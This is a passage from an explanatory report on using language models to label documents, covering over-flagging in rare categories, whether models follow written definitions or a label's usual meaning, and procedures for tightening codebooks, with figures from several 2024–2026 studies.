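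If the definition doesn't settle the case, neither model is necessarily wrong, and the disagreement is a reason to look at the definition. Either way, the document's label is in doubt. If a second model answered "No" for the Boston Pops tapes, an operator would have good reason to read the description, but a second "Yes" would only weakly support the flag.

Reviewing only the documents the models disagree on would leave their shared errors uncorrected. In the tutoring study, such a review would have missed the student whose recording became unclear, because all three models gave the same unsupported diagnosis.

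## Over-flagging and its causes

A sweep over-flags when the model flags more documents than the stated or intended definition covers. The cause can be the prompt, the model or the rarity of the category. When few documents belong to a category, even a modest error rate among the others produces more wrong flags than right ones. On some tasks, models instead miss most of what human readers flag.

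### Over-flagging under which definition

ChatGPT flagged an estimated 91% of the NEH descriptions, but a high flag rate alone doesn't prove over-flagging, because most humanities grants may qualify under a broad enough definition. Without a written definition, a critic can identify flags that are wrong under any plausible definition, such as the one for heating and air-conditioning work, but can't say how many of the others are wrong.

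An operator may also leave part of the intended definition out of the codebook. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates this with a definition of protest that should exclude violent events. When the codebook omits this exclusion, human and model labellers both count violent events as protests. An operator who checked the model against those human labels would find few errors, because the humans and the model followed the same incomplete codebook.

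Wrong flags sometimes reveal a gap in the definition. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, whose members were discussing whether software projects had succeeded after a probationary period. For a label covering compliance with the foundation's policies, the model also flagged emails that only debated whether something was a requirement. The researchers realised that their codebook hadn't made clear that such debates don't count, so some of those flags were arguably right under the original wording. They tightened the rule and corrected some of their own labels.

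### The arithmetic of rare categories

Suppose 200 of 10,000 documents belong to a category under a stated definition. A model with 95% recall flags 190 of them. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it also flags 980 of the 9,800 documents that don't belong.

| | Belongs | Does not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

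Precision is 190 / 1,170, or 16%, so about five in six flags are wrong. In general,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is prevalence. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision varies greatly with prevalence:

| Prevalence | Share of documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.7% | 16% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 51% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 70% |
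| 50% | 52.5% | 90% |

At 2% prevalence, perfect recall would raise precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise precision to 66%. To flag no more than 200 documents in total, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

A test sample with extra positive cases hides this problem. Dunivin and colleagues first tested their prompts on such a sample of 120 emails, and F1 scores for the six labels ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. One of the researchers then checked 60 flagged passages per label from the full collection and found that 8% of the flags were wrong for the label about companies' involvement in a project and 53% for the label about the quality of mentoring. (The paper calls these false-positive rates, but they are shares of the flags, not of the documents that don't belong.) Low prevalence probably explains part of the drop, since only about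 4% of a random sample fit the mentoring label. The rule that the researchers tightened after the first test explains some of the rest.

### Inclusive wording

Broad wording raises the flag rate because the model follows it. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used GPT-5.2 to look for hostility to immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok videos. One prompt asked for the label directly, counting opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant and including subtle implications if they "clearly lean negative". The other asked two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays immigrants negatively, and required a "yes" to both. Of the 25,974 comments, GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% with the direct prompt and 21.8% with the two-question prompt.

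The researchers note that 21.8% is close to the human rate of 21.7%, but the human rate comes from a sample that included extra comments the model had flagged. Of the 5,000 comments that people labelled, people flagged 22.8%, while the model flagged 28.1% with the two-question prompt and 40.0% with the single question. Splitting the question therefore removed most, but not all, of the over-flagging.

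Hakimi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the split, because it stopped the model from flagging a comment just because it combined a word about immigration with a negative tone. But the single-question prompt also used the broader definition, so the narrower wording may explain some of the improvement.

### Keywords and weak inferences

A model can flag a document because of one word in it, or reach the category through several steps that the document doesn't support. Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, sorted such errors by type. Their models matched passages from biomedical articles to a list of more than 29,000 biological processes. In a sample of 20 passages, the models assigned 104 processes that the human labels didn't include. The researchers decided that 18 of these were correct and that the human labels had missed them. The other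 86 were real errors:

| Type of error | Number | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a partial observation as evidence of a whole process | 31 | 36% |
| Adding causal steps that the passage doesn't state | 28 | 33% |
| Reacting to a keyword | 11 | 13% |
| Choosing a term that is too broad or too narrow | 11 | 13% |
| Choosing a term from an unrelated branch of the list | 5 | 6% |

In the paper, the two most common error types account for 29.8% and 26.9% of all 104 cases. An example of a keyword error is assigning "male gonad development" to a passage because it contains the word "testis". The sample is small, and choosing from thousands of technical terms differs from answering yes or no, so these shares may not hold for other sweeps. But unsupported inference is easy to recognise in the NEH case, where ChatGPT linked old concert tapes to "cultural heritage", and cultural heritage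 to inclusion.

The TikTok study found similar errors. An expert labelled 120 of the comments without seeing anyone else's labels, and disagreed with the open model Qwen3.5 on 29 of them. In 26 of these, Qwen had flagged the comment and the expert had not. According to the expert's notes, Qwen repeatedly inferred references to immigrants that weren't in the text, or treated criticism of immigration policy as hostility to immigrants.

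Over-flagging was most extreme in comments about border control. People flagged about a third of the 51 labelled comments on this topic, while the models flagged 78% to 96%, depending on the model and prompt. For example, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged "This border was protected before too" under the single-question prompt.

Some of the other border flags are easier to defend, because the guidelines explicitly counted demands for stricter borders as hostile. Human labellers also often disagreed with each other on this topic, with pairs agreeing only 61% of the time on the 13 border comments that several people labelled. The topic accounted for only about 3% of all disagreements between people and models.

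### No way to answer "not enough information"

When a document is too short or vague to label, a model that must choose "Yes" or "No" has to guess. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), researchers removed answers from reading-comprehension questions so that some had no correct option left. Seven of eight open models still answered at least 87% of those questions. When the prompt listed "none" as an option, every model answered fewer of them, though the rates still ranged from 10% to 56%.

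These were exam-style questions. In a sweep, a model's wrong guess can be "No" as well as "Yes", so a missing option leads to over-flagging only if the model leans towards "Yes" when it's unsure. It may do so when the prompt asks for any connection "at all".

### Safety training

Developers train chatbots to avoid harmful content, which might make a model too quick to label text as hateful. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) looked for this in three small open models that labelled tweets. The table shows the share of hateful or offensive tweets each model missed and the share of other tweets it wrongly flagged.

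| Label | Model | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |

Kotte suggests that Mistral and Qwen over-flag hate speech to avoid seeming permissive, and that Zephyr under-flags offensive language because it is reluctant to apply an unpleasant label. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could account for errors in either direction, which makes them hard to test. Kotte acknowledges that the three models also differ in much more than their safety training. The prompts didn't define hate speech, so some of the wrong flags may reflect a broader definition than the one the human labellers used.

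Kotte also tried a prompt that stressed safety and avoiding harm. All three models flagged slightly less hate speech with it, though one would expect them to flag more if concern about harm caused over-flagging. Comparing a model before and after safety training is a better test, but Majumdar and colleagues made two such comparisons and got opposite results.

### When models flag too little

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) found severe under-flagging in Bengali social media comments. Human labellers marked 46 of 500 comments as hateful. Claude flagged 26, Gemini 11, Grok 10 and ChatGPT 9. On average, the models missed 79.9% of the comments that people had marked. They also made false alarms. A model flagged 14 comments on average, and people had marked only about nine of those as hateful.

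The instructions probably contributed. Both people and models were told to answer "No" when a comment was highly ambiguous, and the models were also told to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate". But people still found 46 hateful comments under the shared rule. The models may also be worse at Bengali than at English, and they received the comments in a spreadsheet instead of one at a time. Pramanik and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models less likely to label comments hateful, which is the opposite of its supposed effect on Mistral and Qwen.

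An operator can't assume that a model over-flags or under-flags in general. Claude flagged almost three times as many Bengali comments as ChatGPT did with the same instructions. Mistral flagged most of the harmless tweets when classifying hate speech, but missed almost a third of the offensive ones. Changing the prompt can also reverse the direction of the error. The true share of hate speech in Kotte's sample was 43.0%. Zephyr's estimate was 36.6% with a prompt describing it as a "deterministic text-classification function" and 47.0% with a prompt instructing it to reason briefly first.

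### Errors that cancel out

With Kotte's standard prompt, Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the tweets were hateful. Of the 500 tweets in the sample, 215 were hateful. Zephyr missed 68 of those and wrongly flagged 68 others, so it also flagged 215. Almost a third of its flags were wrong, but an operator who compared only the totals would have concluded that the labels were excellent.

The same model and prompt can over-flag one collection and under-flag another, depending on how common hateful tweets are in each. If Zephyr made errors at the same rates in a collection where 5% of tweets were hateful, it would flag about 26% of all tweets. In a collection where 80% were hateful, it would flag only about 60%.

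Errors can also cancel out within a single topic. Of the 38 TikTok comments about Islam, people flagged 66% and GPT-5.2 with the two-question prompt flagged 63%, but they agreed on only half. Two labellers flagging at random at those rates would agree on about 54%.

### What the remedies cost

Every remedy for over-flagging may remove correct flags along with wrong ones, so the loss in recall matters as much as the gain in precision.

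Models overuse the option to abstain. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, listing "none" as an answer led ten of eleven models to reject more questions that did have a correct answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* suggests the same. When its tests removed the "Unknown" option, models correctly answered about 66% of the true-or-false questions for which they had chosen it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

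How much recall falls depends on how the abstentions are handled. In the example with 200 documents that belong in the category, suppose that a third of the 190 correct flags became "not enough information". If the program counted these as "No", recall would fall from 95% to about 63%. If people read them instead, no correct flags would have to be lost, but a similar abstention rate across the collection would give them more than 3,000 documents to read. The tutoring study also showed that models given this option do not always use it when they should.

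The operator can require the model to quote the words that justify a flag, and a program can check that the quotation appears in the document. This should catch some invented references, because the model would have nothing to quote. It won't stop keyword errors, because the model can quote the keyword itself. It may also miss documents that belong by implication. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the labelled concepts in their material are implicit, so requiring an explicit mention could reduce recall by up to a fifth. The evidence for this remedy is thin. Dunivin and colleagues say that asking for brief reasons tied to the text improves precision, but a direct comparison with and without quotations would be more convincing.

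On the 5,000 comments that people labelled in the TikTok study, the stricter two-question prompt produced roughly 460 fewer wrong flags than the single-question prompt, but also about 130 fewer correct ones. Human labels confirmed 61% of its flags, up from 49%, while the published flag and agreement rates imply that recall fell from about 85% to about 74%. That may be a good trade when a wrong flag can lose someone a grant, but a bad one when a missed document is a threat of violence.

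**A second pass.** Dunivin and colleagues sent each flagged passage back to GPT-4o with the definition, the model's original reason and a description of two common errors. The model was to reject the flag only if none of the reasons for it held up. The researchers used this check on the four labels with the most wrong flags. Their published rates imply these results for the 60 flagged passages they had checked per label:

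| Label | Correct flags before | Correct flags after | Correct flags lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the foundation's culture | 44 of 60 (73%) | 41 of 45 (91%) | 3 |
| Quality of mentoring | 28 of 60 (47%) | 21 of 26 (81%) | 7 |
| Compliance with policies | 48 of 60 (80%) | 48 of 53 (91%) | 0 |
| Technical and market importance | 32 of 60 (53%) | 30 of 37 (81%) | 2 |

The mentoring label improved most but lost a quarter of its correct flags. The gains might be smaller on new emails, because the researchers had worked out the common errors from these same passages.

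Repeated filtering can remove even more correct labels. Liu and colleagues applied three filtering steps to the biological processes their models had proposed. Precision rose from 6.3% to 20.3%, but recall fell from 62.4% to 40.1%, which means the filters removed more than a third of the correct labels. Most of the remaining labels still didn't match the human ones.

A second pass over flagged documents adds little work when flags are rare, but it can't recover documents the model didn't flag. On the Bengali comments, it would have recovered none of the missed hate speech. Dunivin and colleagues suggest also checking a sample of unflagged documents, and running a second pass over the unflagged documents if the sample contains many misses.

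## Whether the model applies the written definition or the label's usual meaning

Many remedies for over-flagging involve writing a better definition, which helps only if the model applies it. Models learn from their training text what people usually mean by "protest", "harassment" or "DEI". When a prompt defines one of these words differently, the model may follow that definition, use the usual meaning, or mix the two.

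Halterman and Keith compare two protest codebooks, only one of which counts rallies in support of a politician. If a model applies its own idea of "protest" under both, the two sets of labels for the same news stories will be nearly identical, and each will be named after a definition that the model didn't use.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect whether a model applies the written definition or the label's usual meaning, because the two agree on most documents. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stories are about rallies that the codebook excludes from its definition of a protest. A model that labels those 50 as protests can still be right about the other 950, which gives it 95% accuracy. Researchers can test this better by scoring only the documents where the two meanings differ, or by changing the codebook and checking whether the labels change as they should.

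### Seven tests from 2024

Halterman and Keith designed seven tests, the first four of which need no human labels:

| What the operator does | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the format of the replies | Every reply contains a label from the codebook | The model can't follow basic instructions or recall the list of labels |
| Submits a definition copied from the codebook | The model returns that definition's label | The model can't find information in the prompt |
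| Submits an example copied from the codebook | The model returns that example's label | The same |
| Reverses or shuffles the categories | No label changes | The position of an entry affects the labels |
| Adds an irrelevant exclusion rule | The rule changes a label only when it applies | The model misses specific rules, or irrelevant text distracts it |
| Replaces the category names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Each document gets the new name of its category | The model relies on the names more than the definitions |
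| Swaps the names among the definitions | Each document gets the name now attached to its definition | The same |

The exclusion test uses a rule that models could not have learned from ordinary text. The researchers added a note to a category in the codebook saying that it "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to a document. They tested all four combinations of original or altered codebook and original or altered document. The model should withhold the label only when both the codebook and the document are altered. To pass, it must get all four combinations right, because a model that ignores the rule will still get three right.

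The researchers tested small open models, using the codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Three of the four models did well at returning valid labels and matching copied definitions and examples. All four were sensitive to the order of the categories. The two models that went on to the later tests did poorly with the elephant rule, and their labels got worse when the category names were neutral or swapped.

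The elephant result is harder to interpret than it looks because a model fails if it mislabels the original document. Mistral-7B labelled only 49% of the Pakistani stories correctly with the normal codebook, so it would have failed on about half of them without any elephants. The added sentence is also slightly ambiguous, since supporting elephants is not quite the same as discussing one.

Other evidence from the same study is easier to interpret. After the researchers had removed the clarifications and examples from the codebook, Mistral-7B did better when they also removed the definitions and left only the category names. It also labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. In another case, it chose "rally" for a news story that used the word in its first sentence but fitted the definition of a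 demonstration.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, as Halterman and Keith expected, but the tests are still useful, and later studies have repeated several of them.

### Better codebooks and the order of entries

A richer codebook can improve accuracy considerably. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on identifying what one named party had done to another in a news report. The codebook has 15 categories, and keywords are often not enough to choose between them. For example, an activist announcing a hunger strike against the security forces is labelled "threaten", carrying it out is labelled "protest", and ending it after negotiations is labelled "yield".

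The researchers compared three prompts. When the prompt gave only the category names, the four models' mean macro-F1 was 0.457. (Macro-F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones.) Adding short definitions raised it to 0.574, and also adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. All four models did best with the fullest prompt.

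The researchers then reversed the order of the entries in that codebook without changing their wording. On a subset of 312 reports, 21.2% of the labels changed, or about 66 per model. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because about as many labels became correct as became incorrect. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

Reversing the order of the entries in the short codebook changed 25.5% of the labels, and richer definitions reduced this only a little. An operator who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the order made no difference, but it matters a great deal to someone whose grant depends on one label. Operators can check for this effect by labeling a sample of documents twice, with the entries in a different order each time.

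### Neutral and swapped names

He and colleagues also repeated the renaming tests. With neutral names, the models' F1 score, weighted by how common each category is, was 0.566 with the short definitions and 0.519 with the full codebook. Models that saw one labelled example per category but no definitions scored only 0.152. The definitions therefore helped a lot when the names were uninformative.

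With the label names swapped, scores fell sharply to 0.105 and 0.081. For example, the altered codebook used the name "aid" for the definition of a threat. The correct label for a report that North Korea "threatened to shell the Christmas tree" was therefore "aid", but one configuration still labeled it "threaten".

The low scores can't show how much the usual meanings of the names led the models away from the definitions. The researchers warn that they renamed only the entries and left the old names in other parts of the prompt. Under the instructions, a protest made to request something still counted as "PROTEST", and some definitions still contained the old names of other categories. The prompt with swapped names also kept the original examples of correctly formatted answers. A model that answered "protest" might therefore have been following the instructions.

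The leftover names may also explain why the fuller codebook did worse than the short one on both renaming tests, since its instructions mentioned more categories by name.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, give a more detailed picture of what happens after a swap. They used the three collections that Halterman and Keith had prepared and counted how often a model followed the reassigned definition, kept the original label or did neither. These are the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten different rearrangements:

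| Collection | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

The large "neither" column suggests that swapping often disrupted the model's labeling instead of making it revert to the usual meaning. With the Pakistani codebook, swapping disrupted labeling less for Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model. On a smaller sample, Llama followed the new definition for 24.5% of those reports and kept the original label for 45%. On the manifestos, it never followed the new definition.

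This study probably has the same problem with leftover names, because the researchers changed only the label at the top of each entry. In the Pakistani codebook, the entry for assassination explains that the murder of an imam "is an ASSASSINATION". If the label becomes "riot", the entry contradicts itself.

Swapping names also tests something operators rarely need. Few people want a model to call a threat "aid", but many want it to apply an unusual boundary, such as a definition of protest that excludes rallies. A model could pass the neutral-name test by recognising that LABEL_7 is about protests and applying its usual idea of a protest. A model that fails the swapped-name test might still respect an unusual boundary when the name fits the definition.

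People might fail some of these tests too, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give human coders the same altered codebooks. Human coders also learn rules that aren't written in the codebook. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite a codebook for identifying statements in which politicians claim credit for the outcome of European summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. When a model disagrees with the original coders' labels, it may have followed the written definition more closely than they did.

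### Training and worked examples

Halterman and Keith improved poor results by training the models further on documents that people had labelled. This raised Mistral-7B's F1 score on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues found that such training can improve accuracy without making a model more responsive to definitions. They trained two models on each of the three collections, and all six trained versions kept the original label more often after a swap than the untrained versions did. Only one trained version showed a reliable increase in how often it followed the reassigned definitions, of about two percentage points.

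Labelled examples in the prompt have a similar effect. When the researchers reassigned every definition but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B scored only about 0.02 against the new definitions. When they relabelled the examples to match, it scored 0.49 to 0.70, depending on the collection. An operator who rewrites a definition should therefore check every example in the prompt against the new wording, because an example labelled under the old definition may outweigh the new wording.

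### Correct, slightly wrong and wrong definitions

One way to test whether a model applies the written definition is to give it a wrong one and see whether its labels follow it. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) did this with four models that are now old. In one task, the models decided whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. The slightly wrong definition of "entailment" said the second sentence was possibly true given the first, rather than necessarily true. The wrong definition of "contradiction" said the second sentence had to be true if the first was. In another task, the models sorted posts into hate speech, offensive language and normal language.

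The researchers scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guesses:

| Model | Sentence pairs: wrong | Slightly wrong | Correct | Hate speech: wrong | Slightly wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Declined to answer | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Phi-3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
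| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The most telling result is that GPT-4 scored the same with the correct and the slightly wrong definitions of the sentence labels. Many sentences are possibly true given another without following from it, so applying the slightly wrong definition should have caused many more errors. GPT-4 apparently kept to the usual meaning of "entailment". Many codebooks also make small changes to the boundary of a familiar label.

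GPT-4 declined to label the sentence pairs under the wrong definitions, apparently because it detected the contradiction. On the study's other three tasks, including hate speech, it labeled the text under wrong definitions, and the labels were worse. An operator therefore can't rely on the model to reject a faulty definition of harassment.

The study also swapped definitions among the labels. It concludes in its abstract that models often fall back on what they learned in training, particularly in general tasks, but in its discussion of the swaps it concludes that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. For the second claim, it cites the fall in scores after a swap, but GPT-4's score on the sentence pairs fell only from 0.83 to an average of 0.74.

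Mohammadi and colleagues apparently scored these labels against the original ones, since they describe a model that followed a swapped definition as misclassifying the text. Scored this way, a model that followed every swapped definition perfectly would have averaged about −0.2 on three equally common labels. A score of 0.74 therefore means GPT-4 mostly ignored the swaps, which supports the abstract. The score fell more for hate speech, from 0.42 to 0.27, and for posts about mental health, from 0.35 to 0.17. Definitions seem to have had more influence on these specialised tasks, though GPT-4 was still far from following the swapped definitions completely.

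Adding correct definitions raised all four models' scores on hate speech but lowered them on the sentence pairs. Mistral-7B's score on the pairs fell from 0.57 to 0.32.

### Definitions that move the threshold

A definition can change how much a model flags without correcting many of its individual mistakes. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. The models first received only the name of the category, then also received definitions, examples or both. These additions corrected 34.8% of the models' initial errors, but only 20.8% of those where the model had said it was more than 90% confident.

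The researchers also gave the models definitions taken from other collections. With narrow definitions of hate speech, which required an attack on a group, the models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points fewer comments than the human labellers had. With two broad definitions of toxicity, they flagged 9 to 13 points more. The definitions clearly affected the models' labels. But the models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% with every definition, so one could not tell from it that a definition was the wrong one.

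Casanova and colleagues suggest that, before a sweep, the operator ask each model to explain the category in its own words and compare the answer with the written definition. Within a given collection, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41. This correlation is too weak for the check to replace a test on labelled documents, but the check could expose an obvious mismatch. If Fox had asked ChatGPT what makes a project "related to DEI", the answer might have shown whether ChatGPT counted any project meant to reach a wide audience.

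### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have run the elephant, reordering or swapped-name tests on 2026 frontier models. The closest evidence comes from Mamaev and colleagues, whose comparison of rival definitions included Claude Sonnet 5 and two recent open models. Encouragingly, the three models' labels for protests changed far more when the definition's meaning changed than when only its wording did.

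The labels also changed in the expected direction. The models included between 5.5% and 9.1% of the texts under the strictest of five published definitions of protest, and between 66.1% and 72.0% under the broadest. Ranking the definitions by the share of texts included gave the same order for all three models, which would be very unlikely if they had applied one fixed idea of "protest" throughout. When a text reported that militants had stabbed a government minister who survived, all three models counted it as an assassination under a definition that covered failed attempts and excluded it under one that required a death.

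That last pair of definitions allows a strict test that needs no human labels. The narrower definition adds one requirement to the broader one, so every text that meets the narrower definition must also meet the broader one. Of the texts that the models included under the narrower definition, they included 90.4% to 95.5% under the broader one. For the remaining 4.5% to 9.6%, the models must have misapplied at least one of the two definitions.

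Sonnet's labels also changed oddly when the Crowd Counting Consortium's stricter 2024 definition replaced the 2021 one. Sonnet moved 309 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 14 the other way, as it should have. But the total number of included texts fell by only about 55, because about 240 more texts moved from "indeterminate" to "include" than in the opposite direction. A stricter definition alone would not cause this. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of it, and the new edition may have settled some cases that the old one left open.

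Hate speech was the concept least affected by the choice of definition. Rival definitions changed only 2.9% to 5.0% of the labels, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% for paraphrases. No model included more than 3.3% of the comments under any definition, so there were few labels to change. This is a simpler explanation for the small effect than the other possibility, that the models relied on their own idea of hate speech.

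These definitions differ explicitly, such as in whether a protest needs three participants or 50. The results are weaker evidence about definitions that differ in emphasis, like "promotes DEI" and "advances DEI as a viewpoint". They also don't show how much the category's name affects the labels. An operator could test this by labelling a sample of grants twice with the same written definition, calling the category "DEI" the first time and "Category A" the second, and removing every other mention of DEI from the second prompt. If "DEI" produced many more flags, the name would be influencing the model beyond what the definition says.

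## Making a loose definition precise

A model that follows its definition closely still has to guess about cases the definition doesn't cover, and two models may guess differently. An operator can use these disagreements to find where the definition needs another rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a procedure for doing this repeatedly. The procedure made models' labels much more consistent, but there is weaker evidence that it also made them more correct.

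### The repair loop

Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco AI Defense, a vendor of security products for AI systems, and their categories are types of harmful chatbot conversation. They write a separate long codebook, which they call a constitution, for each category. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. It requires a model to find a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening before flagging a conversation. It also covers overlaps with other categories, gives worked examples, and tells the model how readily to flag when it is unsure.

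Each conversation gets two labels per category. "Intent" means the user is trying to cause or obtain harm, and "content" means harmful material appears in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, only intent applies. Only content applies when a user asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse of a real person.

The loop has four steps:

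1. Models from different companies label the same conversations using the current text.
2. An AI agent traces each disagreement to an unclear passage or a missing rule, and drafts a change.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. The models label the conversations again, to check that the change settled the disagreement without causing new ones.

An invented conversation illustrates one of the real rulings on harassment. A user pastes in a message to a named former colleague, "Keep talking about me and you'll regret it", and asks the chatbot to correct the grammar. One model doesn't flag intent, because the user only wants proofreading, while another does, because the user seems about to send a threat. Both readings are reasonable if the definition describes intent only as an attempt to cause or obtain harm. The person in charge rules that asking for help with one's own threat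 counts as intent, and the agent adds this to the definition.

The models then relabel the whole set, because a new rule can affect other conversations. If the agent wrote that any request involving a threat shows intent, the models would also flag a forum moderator who pastes in a threat to ask whether it breaks the forum's rules. Under a separate ruling in the harassment constitution, a threat quoted for reporting or moderation doesn't count as harmful content.

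Disagreements can also come from a single labeler given different wordings or instructions. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) had one model reword a policy without changing its meaning, and a second system label the same texts under both wordings. People reviewed only the texts whose labels differed, revised the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had one model evaluate the same cases under 12 instructions based on how judges read statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. Their procedure then rewrote the rule to bring the 12 readings closer together. None of these methods can find a mistake that every reading shares.

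### Results on real conversations

Berlin and Swanda tested three constitutions, for harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech, on two collections they hadn't used in the loop. One was WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category, six models labelled 200 conversations that an earlier filter had marked as suspicious and 1,000 that looked harmless. Each model labelled them once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution. The table shows how often each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about intent, per 1,000 conversations, with each definition.

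| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

The largest reduction, the headline figure of 57 times, was GPT-5.4 Mini's fall from 22.9 to 0.4 on harassment. Across all 30 comparisons with Opus, counting both intent and content, the median reduction was about 5.5 times and the smallest about 1.5 times.

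These rates also depend on how the researchers weighted the conversations. Suspected harassment made up 0.88% of normal traffic, so the 200 suspicious conversations together count for only 8.8 in every 1,000. A disagreement about one of them adds about 0.04 to the rate, while a disagreement about a harmless-looking conversation adds about 1. The rate of 0.4 therefore means about nine disagreements among the suspicious conversations and none among the harmless-looking ones. The earlier rate of 22.9 means at least 15 disagreements among the harmless-looking ones.

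Most of the improvement thus came from ordinary conversations that only one model had flagged under the paragraph. This is valuable, since a filter that blocks ordinary conversations is a nuisance, but the models agreed less about the suspicious ones than one might expect from 0.4 disagreements per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda mention that as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under the constitution. If that figure describes this sample and each model flagged about 16, nine disagreements would mean the models agreed on roughly 70% of their flags, calculated as for A and B in the first section.

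The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, still disagreed with Opus far more often than the larger models did. In 93% of its disagreements on the combined label (intent or content), Nano had flagged the conversation and Opus hadn't. Nano reacted to harmful keywords without applying the definition's exclusions, for example by treating fictional characters as real targets. A longer definition therefore does little to help a model that can't apply the exclusions in it.

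Berlin and Swanda ran each model only once per conversation and definition. They argue that variation between runs can't exceed the disagreement between models. This needn't hold for every model, but if runs are independent, the average variation between runs for any two models can't exceed their disagreement with each other. The low disagreement rates in the table are therefore also indirect evidence of repeatability.

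### People and models with the same text

The other collection was HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to test chatbots. Four people labelled 392 conversations from it using the full constitutions, and Berlin and Swanda compared three of these people with three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1). On non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on 301 conversations per 1,000, and the models on 84. The gaps were much smaller for harassment (43 for the people and 38 for the models) and hate speech (23 and 14).

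Berlin and Swanda suggest that people can't keep such a long text in mind and fall back on intuition. In their main example, someone asks how to download a copyrighted film for free. The constitution lists piracy as a non-violent crime, but three of the four annotators didn't flag the request. The sample had about a hundred similar cases, and the human disagreement rate of 301 per 1,000 amounts to only 118 conversations. Whether piracy counts could therefore account for most of the human disagreement, depending on which three annotators the researchers compared. A short reminder that it does might have closed much of the gap.

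Non-violent crime gained so much from a longer text because it is a collection of very different things, including piracy, drug manufacture and hacking, and one paragraph is too short to specify which of them belong. When GPT-5.4 labelled the HarmBench conversations under six definitions of the category, including four published ones, any two definitions produced different labels for 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000.

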